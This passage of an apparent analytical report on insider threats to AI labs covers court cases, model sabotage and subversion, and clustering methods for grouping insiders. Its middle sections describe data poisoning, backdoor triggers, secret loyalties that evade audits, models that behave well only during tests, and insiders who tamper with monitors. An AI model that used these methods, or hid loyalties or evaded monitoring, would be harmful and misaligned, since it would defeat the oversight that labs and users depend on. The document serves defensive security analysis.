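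The harm from a theft doesn't grow so steadily. Once a thief has copied the weights, they can still run the model if the lab finds out a week later. Early discovery helps if the thief hasn't yet used the files or passed them on, because a court can order their deletion, though the lab has to trust that no other copy exists.

Unauthorised use can also lead to other kinds of harm. Some labs keep a "helpful-only" version of a model, which follows instructions without the usual refusals. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an essay on models that covertly serve one party, Banerjee worries that a malicious insider could ask a helpful-only model to devise new ways of tampering with other models. He considers automated research of this kind the most dangerous route. The lab's records might show only that a researcher used a model, which is routine.

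### Recorded cases

There are few public cases of insiders harming AI companies, and the evidence for them varies. A conviction means prosecutors proved the charge to a jury. An allegation in a civil lawsuit is one side's account, and a company statement may be even less complete.

Linwei Ding developed software for Google's supercomputing data centres. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. According to a timeline that the security company SentinelOne based on the indictment, Google began investigating in early December 2023, about 18 months after the first upload, and locked his laptop 27 days later,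 after he had resigned. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions but upheld those for theft, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison, less one day. The Justice Department is appealing the reversal of the espionage convictions, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

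Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its chatbot Grok, in August 2025. xAI alleges that Li copied trade secrets from his work laptop to personal storage on the day he received millions of dollars in company stock, and resigned three days later to join OpenAI, according to CCN's explainer *Elon Musk*. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI, and Lin permanently dismissed that case in June 2026. She found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation during recruitment, according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never obtained xAI's secrets, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Suffers Second Court Blow In A Month*. The suit against Li is separate,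 so the dismissal doesn't settle whether he copied the files.

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said the interference hadn't affected its commercial products or its large language models, and that online claims of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were seriously exaggerated. In November Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The claims against the intern remain allegations. ByteDance had reason to understate the damage to its customers and to overstate it in court, so neither its public statement nor the sum it sought is a good measure of the loss.

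On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, at about 3:15 that morning. According to xAI, the change instructed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, broke company policy and bypassed the normal review. The company promised round-the-clock monitoring and stricter checks on employees' changes. It didn't name the person responsible or give a motive, and no court has examined its account.

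The Grok case is a mild example of changing a model's behaviour. The person altered the model's instructions, not its weights, users noticed the same day, and xAI could restore the old text. If the person had changed the model through training instead, xAI could not have undone the change by deleting a sentence. None of the four cases is mainly about unauthorised use.

A fifth case from 2026 doesn't fit the four classes. Taiwanese prosecutors detained an employee of the chipmaker Nvidia in a smuggling investigation, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Smuggling chips gives computing power to people who aren't supposed to have it, without necessarily revealing a secret or involving a model. A chipmaker that sorts its insiders by harm would need a class for this, but a lab that only uses chips might not.

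### How much harm a theft does

The kind of harm Ding did is easier to identify than the amount. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, his lawyer told the jury that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". Prosecutors pointed to his statements to investors, including his claim that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

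The sentence didn't resolve this disagreement. Chhabria said the standard range of zero to six months didn't fully reflect how serious the theft was, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. He also ordered Ding to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) puts the fine at $25,000, while Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts it at $2,500. Either way, the amounts are tiny compared with what Google must have spent developing its chips.

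In October the US State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected with Ding. It said that Zhisuan, the company he founded, had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, a finding that didn't require a trial.

A lab has to classify insiders before courts and governments agree on how large a loss a theft caused. It can put an insider in the theft class and estimate the loss by asking whether a competitor has the means to use the files and what the competitor would do with them.

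### Why theft gets more attention than tampering

Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies and governments have neglected integrity. Companies have a strong incentive to keep their systems available, because outages lose revenue and annoy customers. Confidentiality is getting more attention, and RAND's study of model weights gives labs a list of attacks and a set of security levels. No equivalent framework exists for integrity. Companies do have a reputation to protect, but Banerjee and Aarne think this hasn't led to enough research on integrity.

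RAND's list fits this complaint, since it covers only theft. Older research on insiders did cover damage, as CERT's 49 sabotage cases show, but it neglected damage that leaves everything apparently working. An employer generally notices when someone wipes its servers but may not notice this subtler kind of harm.

Tampering with a model is also harder to find than tampering with ordinary software. Programmers write software as explicit instructions, so a reviewer can compare the current version with the last approved one and see what changed. But a model learns its behaviour from data. Every training run changes a huge number of weights, and a reviewer can't tell which changes came from a few malicious examples.

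As evidence that such attacks already happen, Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who planted text in public code repositories. In 2025 the text got into the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and allowed users to get around its safety restrictions. They also cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. The same number worked in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). This suggests that size offers little protection, but it doesn't prove that the same is true of frontier models, which are much larger.

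Pliny's attack is hard to classify by access, because he had no access to DeepSeek's systems and would not have appeared on any list of its permissions. An analyst who started from the harm, a model that ignores its safety restrictions, would have asked where the training data came from and might have considered the strangers who write it.

However, outsiders probably can't do everything insiders can. Banerjee points out that someone who poisons public data can't see much of what happens to it afterwards, and he expects such a person to create only basic backdoors. An insider may know which data the lab filters out and may be able to act at later stages of training. If Banerjee is right, the most serious kinds of tampering still require inside access, whether by an employee or by an outsider who has taken over an employee's account.

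### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide integrity attacks into sabotage and subversion. Model sabotage makes a model worse, for example less intelligent or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes the model itself advance the attacker's interests. They describe three forms of subversion:

- **Systematic ideological bias:** The model consistently favours a political position, such as that of the Chinese Communist Party.
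- **Basic backdoors:** The model behaves normally until it meets a trigger, then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code.
- **Sophisticated secret loyalties:** The model works towards the attacker's goals in many different situations and needs no particular trigger.

The main practical difference between these attacks is how easily a lab can detect them. Sabotage should appear in performance monitoring and standard capability tests, because it is meant to lower the results. Standard evaluations can also reveal a consistent political bias fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find because a tester who doesn't know the trigger sees a normal model. A model with a sophisticated loyalty might detect a test and behave well until it ends. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models weren't yet capable of this kind of scheming on an attacker's behalf, but might be soon.

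Sabotage is easy to detect only if the lab knows what result to expect. Suppose an insider makes a new model 2 percent worse on every test. If nobody has trained a model of that size before, the engineers may blame the design. Banerjee and Aarne also concede that states are unlikely to spend much on sabotaging AI at current levels of capability. They expect this to change if AI becomes central to weapons, since states have sabotaged military technology before. Stuxnet, for example, was malicious software that attacked Iran's nuclear programme.

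Subverting a model can cause harm that replacing the model wouldn't reverse. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence taking over the accounts of engineers at an AI company in 2028 and subverting a popular coding model, which then writes subtly insecure software for American customers. By the time the company finds out nine months later, banks, government agencies and defence contractors have used the model for nearly all their new code and can't tell which parts of that code are safe. The scenario is fictional and assumes that every stage of the attack works.

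They propose four defences. Infrastructure security keeps attackers away from the training systems and includes access controls, logs that nobody can alter, and insider threat programmes. Data auditing checks what goes into the model and where it came from. Model auditing tests the finished model for suspicious behaviour, or checks the weights for signs of it. AI control is designed to work even if the other defences fail, by monitoring the deployed model to block harmful actions. Only infrastructure security deals directly with the insider. The other three detect the damage and would work in much the same way against an outsider like Pliny.

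### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately put into a model, to serve one party's interests. A research agenda published in 2026 describes loyalties by how often they are active and how much freedom the model has in acting on them. A model with a very narrow loyalty inserts one particular flaw when a particular marker appears. With a very broad loyalty, it looks for chances to help that party in every conversation and decides how to do so. The agenda treats narrow loyalties as already feasible, but nobody has yet shown whether current methods can produce broad ones.

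The evidence for narrow loyalties includes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained versions of Qwen 2.5, an openly available Chinese model, to favour a particular party under certain conditions. Auditors who could only question the models and read their answers couldn't distinguish them from unaltered versions under realistic conditions. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. Qwen 2.5 is far less capable than a frontier model, so the experiment is better evidence that such audits can fail than of how a loyal frontier model would behave.

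Auditing is difficult partly because the auditor has to guess whom the model might serve. Suppose a lab lists 200 governments, companies and individuals and tests the model's loyalty to each in 50 situations. Each test needs a matching one with a different name, to check that the model isn't simply giving a reasonable answer. Software could run the resulting 20,000 tests, but a model whose loyalty depends on an unknown trigger could pass them all.

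Other defences have gaps too. Reading the training data isn't enough, because data that looks harmless can sometimes pass on a trait from one model to another. Researchers who examine a model's inner workings would have to distinguish loyalty to a company from ordinary knowledge about it. Monitoring can limit a disloyal model to small, subtle actions, but an insider who can tamper with the model may also be able to tamper with the monitor. The agenda calls for building test models with known loyalties, trying existing defences on them, studying which attacks are practical, protecting the monitoring systems, and finding ways to remove a loyalty without knowing its trigger.

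It also recommends that labs restrict access to the training process for everyone, including executives, because a model might secretly serve an executive. This is difficult for an ordinary insider threat programme, whose staff ultimately work for the executives they would have to investigate. Sorting by harm at least leads a lab to consider executives, whom it might overlook if it started with disgruntled employees.

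The harm alone doesn't identify a secret loyalty, though. In July 2025 users discovered that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said it hadn't intended this. If so, the behaviour wasn't a secret loyalty, because nobody put it there on purpose, although its effect on users might have been the same. An investigator would still have to ask about intent, which sorting by harm was supposed to postpone.

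### Advantages for the defender

Banerjee is fairly optimistic about addressing secret loyalties and calls the problem "very tractable". Most of the security measures he recommends already exist, including monitoring, tamper-proof logs and a requirement that several people approve important changes. He thinks they need little new research, and that the main obstacle is getting labs to implement them. However, he describes auditing models and filtering data as fundamentally difficult problems.

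His essay also suggests that a lab has some structural advantages over an insider who wants to plant a loyalty in a model. A thief only has to get one copy out once, but an insider who alters a model needs the lab to adopt the altered version as its main model, which a company is unlikely to do without broad agreement between teams. The attacker can't avoid this adoption step, so the lab can add checks there.

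The attacker's risk of being caught can also grow over time. If the lab replaces its model every year and each new model starts without the loyalty, the attacker has to plant it again each time. If the lab has a 20 percent chance of catching each attempt, its chance of catching the attacker at least once over three generations is about 49 percent (1 − 0.8³).

This advantage may not last. Banerjee expects a sensible attacker to wait until a model can pass its loyalty on to its successors, since one successful attempt might then be enough. He thought a secret loyalty in Claude 4 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2025, would have gained an attacker nothing valuable, but newer models do much more of the work of building AI. He also admits that the security measures would reduce productivity somewhat. A lab racing its competitors may put off the extra approvals, and without them it would not have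 the advantage.

### The cases under all four views

The four main cases can also test the different ways of sorting insiders. In the table below, capability refers to RAND's scale, and everything about the last three cases relies on the companies' own accounts:

| Case | Status | Capability | Motive | Access | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Convicted of theft; espionage convictions overturned; both sides appealing | OC3, as an insider | Disputed: his own business, or benefit to China | Confidential files on chips and data-centre software | Theft of know-how |
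| Li, xAI | Allegation in a civil suit | OC3, as an insider | Unproven; he planned to join a competitor | An engineer's files on Grok | Alleged theft of know-how |
| Intern, ByteDance | Company statement and civil suit | OC3, as an insider | Not established | Training jobs in a research project | Alleged sabotage of training |
| Unnamed person, xAI | Company statement | OC3, if an employee | Not disclosed | Grok's system prompt | Unauthorised change to behaviour |

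Capability can't be used to separate the cases, because RAND puts insiders in OC3 whatever their skill. Skill is also hard to judge from the evidence. In August, Chhabria called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing less than two weeks later, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google’s property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Both descriptions may be fair, since an amateurish theft can still be persistent, but an analyst could base a rating of Ding's skill on either one.

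Motive is unknown or disputed in every case. The judge and jury reached different conclusions about Ding's motive even after an 11-day trial. Chhabria wrote that the evidence suggested only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). By then Ding had finished the copying for which the jury convicted him. He may not have had that motive while he was copying, so Google could hardly have used it to sort him.

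Access was the easiest attribute for the employers to know in advance. Google had given Ding confidential information for his job, and an employer can normally check who can interrupt a training run or edit a system prompt. The companies also knew roughly how skilled their employees were, since they had hired them for those skills. Google could in principle have learned of Ding's business interests, but he didn't disclose them. According to the indictment, a colleague scanned his badge while he was in China to make it look as though he was in the office (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*).

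A lab can work out from a person's access what harms they could do, but not which they will do. Ding could read confidential designs, so theft of know-how was an obvious possibility. He also wrote software that ran in Google's data centres, so sabotage may have been possible too. A lab that sorts its staff by harm in advance would have to put someone like him in at least two groups.

A single class can also contain acts that need different controls. Ding's copying and the copying of model weights are both theft, but a limit on outgoing data that would delay the theft of weights for hours might not have slowed him down. The timing also varied. xAI alleges that Li copied files three days before he resigned, much like the departing employees in CERT's study, whereas Ding started 19 months before he left. A review of downloads in an employee's final month might have caught the copying that xAI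 alleges, but would have missed most of Ding's.

Four cases are too few to show which harms are most common, and they aren't a fair sample, because the public hears only about insiders whom someone detected and publicised. Suppose insiders commit 20 thefts and make 20 hidden changes to models, and companies detect half the thefts but only one in 20 of the changes. The companies would know of ten thefts and one hidden change, although the two were equally common. Even after detecting an insider, a company may dismiss the person quietly, especially if a lawsuit would reveal more secrets or alarm its customers. The Grok case became public because the chatbot's strange answers appeared on a social network, so a change that users didn't notice would not be in the table.

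## When two insiders count as the same threat

A lab has to decide how alike two insiders must be before it can cover them with one threat scenario. Statistical formulas can make the comparison explicit, but the results for the same two people can differ greatly depending on whether the analyst compares their attributes, their powers or the controls that would stop them.

### Five insiders at one lab

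Suppose a lab is worried about five people. The people are fictional, and so is the lab's judgement of which controls would work against each one:

| Insider | Works for a state | Powers | Harm | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a researcher leaving for a start-up | No | Read weights, change training code | Steals weights | Export limits, access trimming |
| B, a researcher working for a state | Yes | Read weights, change training code | Steals weights | Export limits, access trimming, vetting |
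| C, an aggrieved cluster administrator | No | Read weights, run the cluster | Damages training runs | Two-person approval |
| D, a technician bribed by a state | Yes | Touch hardware | Steals weights through the hardware | Hardware encryption, vetting |
| E, an engineer | No | Change training code, change training data | Plants hidden behaviour in a model | Two-person approval |

Export limits cap how much data can leave the cluster, and access trimming removes permissions that people don't need for their work. Both would hinder A and B, who would send the weights out over the network. Vetting might uncover B's ties to a state, but it probably wouldn't help with A, who had no plans to leave when the lab hired them. D would avoid the network by removing a disk or tampering with a server, so the lab would need encryption that makes the data unreadable to anyone handling the hardware. Regular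 vetting might also reveal the bribe. C and E make changes that an attentive colleague would reject, so the lab would require a second person to approve each change.

### Attribute distance

Gower's distance, a formula from 1971, combines categories and numbers in one comparison. For each attribute k, the analyst gives two adversaries x and y a difference δₖ between 0 and 1. For a category, such as sponsor, the difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. For a number, it is the gap between their values divided by the range of values in the whole set. The distance is the weighted average of these differences:

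d(x, y) = Σ wₖ δₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ

The distance ranges from 0 for two adversaries who match on every attribute to 1 for two who differ as much as possible on every attribute. The weight wₖ is the analyst's judgement of how much attribute k matters.

A crude way to measure how closely an insider fits a profile is to count how many of Sandia's seven attributes match. This method weights every attribute equally and ignores partial differences, so it treats low access as being as far from medium access as from high access. An analyst can preserve the order of the grades by converting them to numbers.

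To see what the weights do, suppose A has been preparing for 1 month, B for 25 months and D for 13, and that C and E fall somewhere in between. The range is then 24 months. The differences are:

| Attribute | A and B | B and D |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | 1 | 0 |
| Harm | 0 | 0 |
| Access | 0 | 1 |
| Preparation time | 1 | 0.5 |
| Distance with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Distance if access counts double | 0.4 | 0.5 |

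B is closer to the technician if all weights are equal, but closer to the other researcher if access counts double. Gower's formula requires the analyst to write the weights down, so a colleague can dispute them, but it doesn't determine what they should be.

The distances also depend on who else is on the list. If the lab added a spy who had been preparing for just over 20 years, the range would grow to 240 months. With equal weights, the distance between A and B would then fall from 0.5 to 0.275, even though neither of them had changed.

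### Shared powers

Some descriptions are sets, such as a list of what a person can do. The Jaccard index compares two sets by dividing the number of elements they share by the number of different elements in both:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

A and B have the same two powers, so they score 1. A and C share one of the three powers they have between them, the power to read weights, so they score 1/3. A and E also score 1/3, because the one power they share is changing training code. C and E share no powers, so they score 0, and D scores 0 with everyone for the same reason.

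These scores depend on how finely the lab divides up its permissions. If it lists reading the finished weights and reading checkpoints as separate powers, A and C share two powers out of four and their score rises to 1/2. An analyst should therefore settle the list of powers before looking at the scores. Otherwise the analyst could easily keep splitting powers until two people look alike.

The index also gives a low score to pairs with very different amounts of access. Suppose a senior administrator has both of A's powers and eight others. A and the administrator score only 2/10, although the administrator could carry out A's theft in the same way.

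### Dominance

An analyst who cares about this last point can check for dominance instead. Insider x dominates insider y if x can do everything that y can:

P(y) ⊆ P(x)

P(x) is the set of x's powers. For graded attributes, such as skill and funding, x dominates y if x's grade is at least as high as y's on every attribute. By definition, each of RAND's operational capacities dominates those below it, and a composite adversary dominates every member of its group.

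Unlike distance, dominance has a direction. The senior administrator dominates A, but not vice versa. An analyst can measure how far x dominates y as the share of y's powers that x also has, |P(x) ∩ P(y)| / |P(y)|. The administrator has all of A's powers, so the score is 1. In the other direction it is 0.2, because A has only a fifth of the administrator's powers.

Among the five insiders, A and B dominate each other because their powers are identical. In every other pair, neither insider dominates the other. Such pairs are common when people have specialised jobs, so grouping insiders by dominance alone would leave a lab with almost as many groups as jobs.

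Where one insider dominates another, a lab can defend against only the stronger one if its defences block every route that insider could take. If the lab has considered only the route it expects the stronger insider to use, the weaker one may still succeed by another. For example, requiring approval for every administrative command could stop the senior administrator from copying the weights that way, but it wouldn't affect A, who never uses administrative commands.

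### Overlap in controls

RAND's security levels, which match controls to attackers, suggest a fourth test: two adversaries are alike to the extent that the same controls stop both. This is an inference from how RAND builds the levels, and it leads to the Jaccard index again, applied to controls instead of powers:

O(x, y) = |K(x) ∩ K(y)| / |K(x) ∪ K(y)|

K(x) is the set of controls that would work against x. A and B share two of the three controls in their combined sets, so their overlap is 2/3. C and E have the same single control, so their overlap is 1. B and D share only vetting, out of four controls in their combined sets, so their overlap is 1/4. Every other pair has an overlap of 0.

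A lab could compile part of the set of controls for each insider from public records. ATT&CK, a database maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, lists techniques that attackers have used in real intrusions. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Al-Sada, Sadighian and Oligeri, 2023), a survey of research on the database, explains that it links techniques to ways of detecting and mitigating them. For example, it lists two mitigations for hiding communications with asymmetric cryptography, which uses different keys to encrypt and decrypt: network intrusion prevention and inspection of encrypted traffic. An analyst could list the techniques each insider would need, collect the mitigations and calculate the overlap. The lab would probably have to add controls specific to AI, such as approval for changes to training data.

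Control overlap is the most practical of the four tests because it compares what the lab would have to build. But it treats every control as equally important, so a control that only delays an insider counts as much as one that stops them. It also ignores differences in cost. Suppose export limits and access trimming cost $1 million each and vetting costs $6 million. If the analyst weights the controls by cost, A and B share $2 million of the $8 million in defences, and their overlap falls from 2/3 to 1/4.

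### Turning pairs into groups

Pairwise scores alone don't determine the groups, because one insider can resemble two others who don't resemble each other. A scores 1/3 on shared powers with both C and E, but C and E have no powers in common. An analyst who sets the cut-off at 1/3 and joins everyone linked by a chain of similar pairs would still put A, B, C and E in one group.

Complete-linkage clustering prevents such chains. Each insider starts in a separate group. The analyst scores every pair of groups by their two least similar members, joins the groups with the highest score, and repeats this until no remaining merger would reach the cut-off τ. Every pair in a finished group then satisfies:

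sim(x, y) ≥ τ

*Efficient Attack Correlation and Identification of Attack Scenarios based on Network-Motifs* (Haas, Wilkens and Fischer, 2019) used this method to group attacks on computer networks by the pattern of connections between attackers and victims. For example, many machines flooding one victim form a different pattern from a worm spreading from machine to machine.

Suppose the lab uses control overlap with a cut-off of 1/2. It first joins C and E, which have a score of 1, and then A and B, which have a score of 2/3. D can't join A and B because it has no control in common with A. The groups are therefore AB, CE and D. Any cut-off above 0 and up to 2/3 would give the same groups, which is reassuring because the lab has no particular reason to choose 1/2.

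Haas and colleagues had a better basis for their cut-off. They simulated 1,000 attacks of each of six known kinds, with 100 machines in each attack. The least similar pair of the same kind scored about 88 percent, and the most similar pair of different kinds scored about 79 percent. Any cut-off between those values would separate the six kinds correctly. A lab usually can't do this, because it has no set of insiders whose correct groups it already knows.

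The choice of what to compare matters more than the exact cut-off in this example:

| What the lab compares | Groups |
|---|---|
| Sponsor (a state or not) | BD, ACE |
| Powers, with a cut-off of 1/2 | AB, C, D, E |
| Harm (theft or tampering) | ABD, CE |
| Controls, with a cut-off of 1/2 | AB, CE, D |

If a large intelligence agency is behind B and D, grouping the insiders by RAND's scale gives the same result as grouping them by sponsor, because A, C and E would all be in OC3. Grouping by harm would separate C from E if the lab counted sabotage and hidden changes to a model as different harms.

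The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree. It starts with n, the number of pairs that both groupings put together. It then corrects for e, the number expected by chance, and m, the average number of pairs that each grouping puts together:

ARI = (n − e) / (m − e)

A score of 1 means the groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance. The five insiders form ten pairs. Grouping by controls puts two of those pairs together (AB and CE), and grouping by harm puts four together (AB, AD, BD and CE), so n is 2, e is 2 × 4 / 10 = 0.8 and m is 3. The index is (2 − 0.8) / (3 − 0.8), or about 0.55. The grouping by controls scores 0.62 against the grouping by powers but only 0.09 against the grouping by sponsor.

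In this example, knowing an insider's powers or intended harm would let the lab predict fairly well which controls that person calls for, but knowing their sponsor would barely help. This result depends on the controls the lab chose for each person, so another lab would have to repeat the calculation with its own list.

### Who should represent a group

Haas and colleagues represent each group by its most typical member, the one with the highest total similarity to the others. A and B tie under this rule, because each one's total is just their similarity to each other.

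Suppose the lab adds F, another researcher working for a state, who would use a portable drive if the network failed. The three controls that work against B also work against F, and blocked drive ports are a fourth. F's overlap is 1/2 with A and 3/4 with B, so all three belong together at a cut-off of 1/2. Each insider's overlaps with the other two add up to 1.17 for A, 1.42 for B and 1.25 for F, which makes B the most typical.

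A lab that designed its defences for B would leave the drive ports open. Haas and colleagues want to recognise new attacks of a known kind, so the most typical member is a sensible choice for them. A lab wants to stop the whole group, so it should choose F, because the controls needed against F include those needed against everyone else. Without F, it should choose B over A for the same reason. If no member requires all the group's controls, the lab can combine them without inventing a composite adversary who would.

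For the original five insiders, the lab could write these scenarios:

1. **Theft over the network (A and B).** A researcher who can read weights and change training code secretly works for a state. They try to send the weights out of the cluster. The lab relies on export limits, access trimming and vetting. To test the scenario, the security team uses a researcher's account to send out a large harmless file and measures how much gets through before someone stops it.
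2. **Unauthorised changes (C and E).** An employee who can run the cluster or change training code and data makes a harmful change without permission. They want either to ruin a training run or to plant hidden behaviour in the model. The lab relies on two-person approval. The security team submits harmful changes of both kinds and checks whether the second person rejects them.
3. **Theft through hardware (D).** A technician takes a bribe from a state and removes a disk that holds weights. The lab relies on hardware encryption and vetting. The security team removes a disk and tries to read it.

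The second scenario shows a weakness of grouping by controls. If the second person approves the change by mistake, engineers may soon notice a ruined run, but hidden behaviour could survive into the finished model. The lab can prevent both acts in the same way but would need separate plans to detect and recover from each.

### Changing one control

Suppose the administrators complain that two-person approval delays urgent repairs. The lab exempts them and instead keeps backups of every checkpoint in a place the administrators can't access. C can still ruin a run, but the lab can resume it from a backup.

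Backups don't stop E, because if E alters the training code, the lab backs up the altered model too and may not know which copy is clean. C and E therefore no longer share a control. Their overlap falls from 1 to 0, and the groups become AB, C, D and E. The lab needs a fourth scenario, although all five people have the same jobs, motives and aims as before.

If the lab added the backups without exempting the administrators, C and E would share one control out of two, which would keep them together at a cut-off of exactly 1/2. If it then began auditing finished models for hidden behaviour, as a control against E, their overlap would fall to 1/3 and they would separate, so better defences can increase the number of scenarios.

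This is circular because the lab needs groups to choose its controls but needs a list of controls to form the groups. The lab can reduce the problem by listing every control it could reasonably adopt, whether or not it has installed them, and regrouping the insiders once it has decided which controls to build. If it listed only installed controls, it would repeat a mistake the IAEA warns against, where analysts overlook an adversary because current security stops them.

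### Tests on outside hacking groups

Researchers have tried similar methods on real attackers, mostly hacking groups linked to states. They often judge the results by the silhouette score, which measures whether each member is closer to its own group than to the next one:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a member's average distance from the rest of its own group, and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. The score runs from −1 to 1. A member scoring near 1 is clearly in the right group, one near 0 is on the border between two groups, and one below 0 is closer to another group. As a rule of thumb, an average score above 0.7 indicates strong groups, and one below 0.25 indicates very little structure.

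The distance between any two of the five insiders can be defined as 1 minus their control overlap. B is 1/3 away from A and 3/4 away from D, the nearest other group, so B's score is (3/4 − 1/3) / (3/4), or about 0.56. The average for all five is 0.64, counting D as 0 because D is the only member of its group. However, fictional people are easy to group, and the scores for real attackers can be far lower.

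In *The Procedural Semantics Gap in ATT&CK-in-STIX*, Ferraz, Sonaglio and colleagues (2025) tried to group the campaigns (single operations over a limited period) in MITRE's database by which techniques they included. The best silhouette score was only 0.03 to 0.05 however many groups they allowed, and changing the settings didn't help. They also arranged each campaign's techniques by stage of attack and looked for shared sequences. Randomly generated campaigns had about as much in common as real ones, so much of the resemblance came from techniques that many attackers use.

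*An Unsupervised Learning Approach For A Reliable Profiling Of Cyber Threat Actors* (Shahid, Noor and Rashid, 2025) grouped the attackers themselves by comparing the words in 1,200 reports on 129 attackers, covering 2012 to 2023. Its best grouping scored 0.095, which was higher than the standard methods tested but still low enough that most attackers were near a border between groups. Comparing words may also pick up similarities between the reports' writers.

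Neither result proves that attackers don't fall into natural groups. Ferraz and colleagues blame the incomplete public record, in which a campaign's entry usually contains only what one investigation found. Only 43 percent of the techniques in the database appear in any campaign. Two operations by the same people could look unrelated if investigators saw the beginning of one and the end of the other.

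Better weights can make a large difference. Chen, Vaitheeshwari and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering APT Groups Through Cyber Threat Intelligence by Weighted Similarity Measurement*, used 709 reports to compare the techniques, software, target countries and target industries of 35 hacking groups. They first used plain cosine similarity, which treats each description as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. This gave a silhouette score of 0.05 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.06 against groupings they had drawn up from published reports. They then used machine learning to weight the features by how well they distinguished known groups. The best version had a silhouette score of 0.76 and an adjusted Rand index of 0.63.

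These scores probably overstate how well the method works. Chen and colleagues say they based training on 19 labelled hacking groups, and they also calculated the Rand index on 19 labelled groups. They held back only four others for a separate check. Another version of their method had a silhouette score of 0.68 but a Rand index of only 0.28. Its groups were neat but mostly wrong, so a high silhouette score by itself is weak evidence that the groups are right.

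The security company FireEye had similar trouble choosing weights. *Going ATOMIC* (Berninger, 2019) describes how the company's analysts tracked thousands of clusters of hacking activity they couldn't yet attribute to anyone. They built a model to find clusters that might belong to the same attackers. It scored similarity in malware, infrastructure and other topics separately, then averaged the scores. The analysts felt that malware should count for more than, say, the industries an attacker targets, but they couldn't agree on weights free from their own biases.

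FireEye created thousands of artificial clusters by drawing random samples from the records of well-known hacking groups. It labeled two samples from the same group as similar and two from different groups as dissimilar, which gave the model enough examples to learn the weights. The company began using the model in December 2018, and Berninger reports that it soon helped analysts find or justify dozens of mergers between clusters. He doesn't report how many of its suggestions were wrong.

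### Applying these results to insiders

FireEye's model also gives less weight to features that many attackers share. It multiplies how often a feature appears in a group's record by ln(1/p), where p is the share of groups that have the feature. If 90 percent of groups send deceptive emails, the multiplier for that feature is about 0.1. If 2 percent use a piece of malware, its multiplier is about 3.9.

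A lab could do the same with permissions. Everyone can read the staff directory, so sharing that permission would have a multiplier of 0. If 40 of the lab's 2,000 employees can copy weights, sharing that permission would have a multiplier of 3.9. But rare permissions aren't always dangerous, so the lab would still have to decide which ones matter. If only one person can edit the cafeteria menu, that permission would get a multiplier of 7.6, almost twice the multiplier for copying weights.

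The learned weights are harder to transfer, because they depend on attackers who repeat themselves. Mouchoux and Moerman (2024), in *To Change Or To Stick*, searched more than 17,000 articles about cyberattacks for habits, meaning pairs of techniques that tended to appear together in articles about the same attacker. The five attackers with the most pairs had 590 between them, of which 445 were distinct. They interpret these habits as signatures, since changing how an organisation works is difficult and costly.

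An insider who steals one file and resigns leaves no comparable history. Even an employee who copies documents for a year may use the same permission every time, which reveals little about their habits. Investigators could learn about such a person mostly from one incident at one employer, so they may have nothing to draw artificial samples from.

FireEye also had a different purpose. It wanted to know whether two sets of activity came from the same attackers, while a lab wants to know whether the same defences would stop two people who have probably never met. The same export limit can stop two hacking groups that use entirely different malware. A and C, however, could both use the power to read weights for acts that need different controls.

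A lab has better data on what its employees can do than these researchers have on outside groups. Public reports show only fragments of an outside group's capabilities, whereas the lab can look up most of its employees' permissions and knows which controls it has installed. Its records are weakest on undocumented ways of getting access, such as a borrowed password, and on whether a control would work against a particular person.

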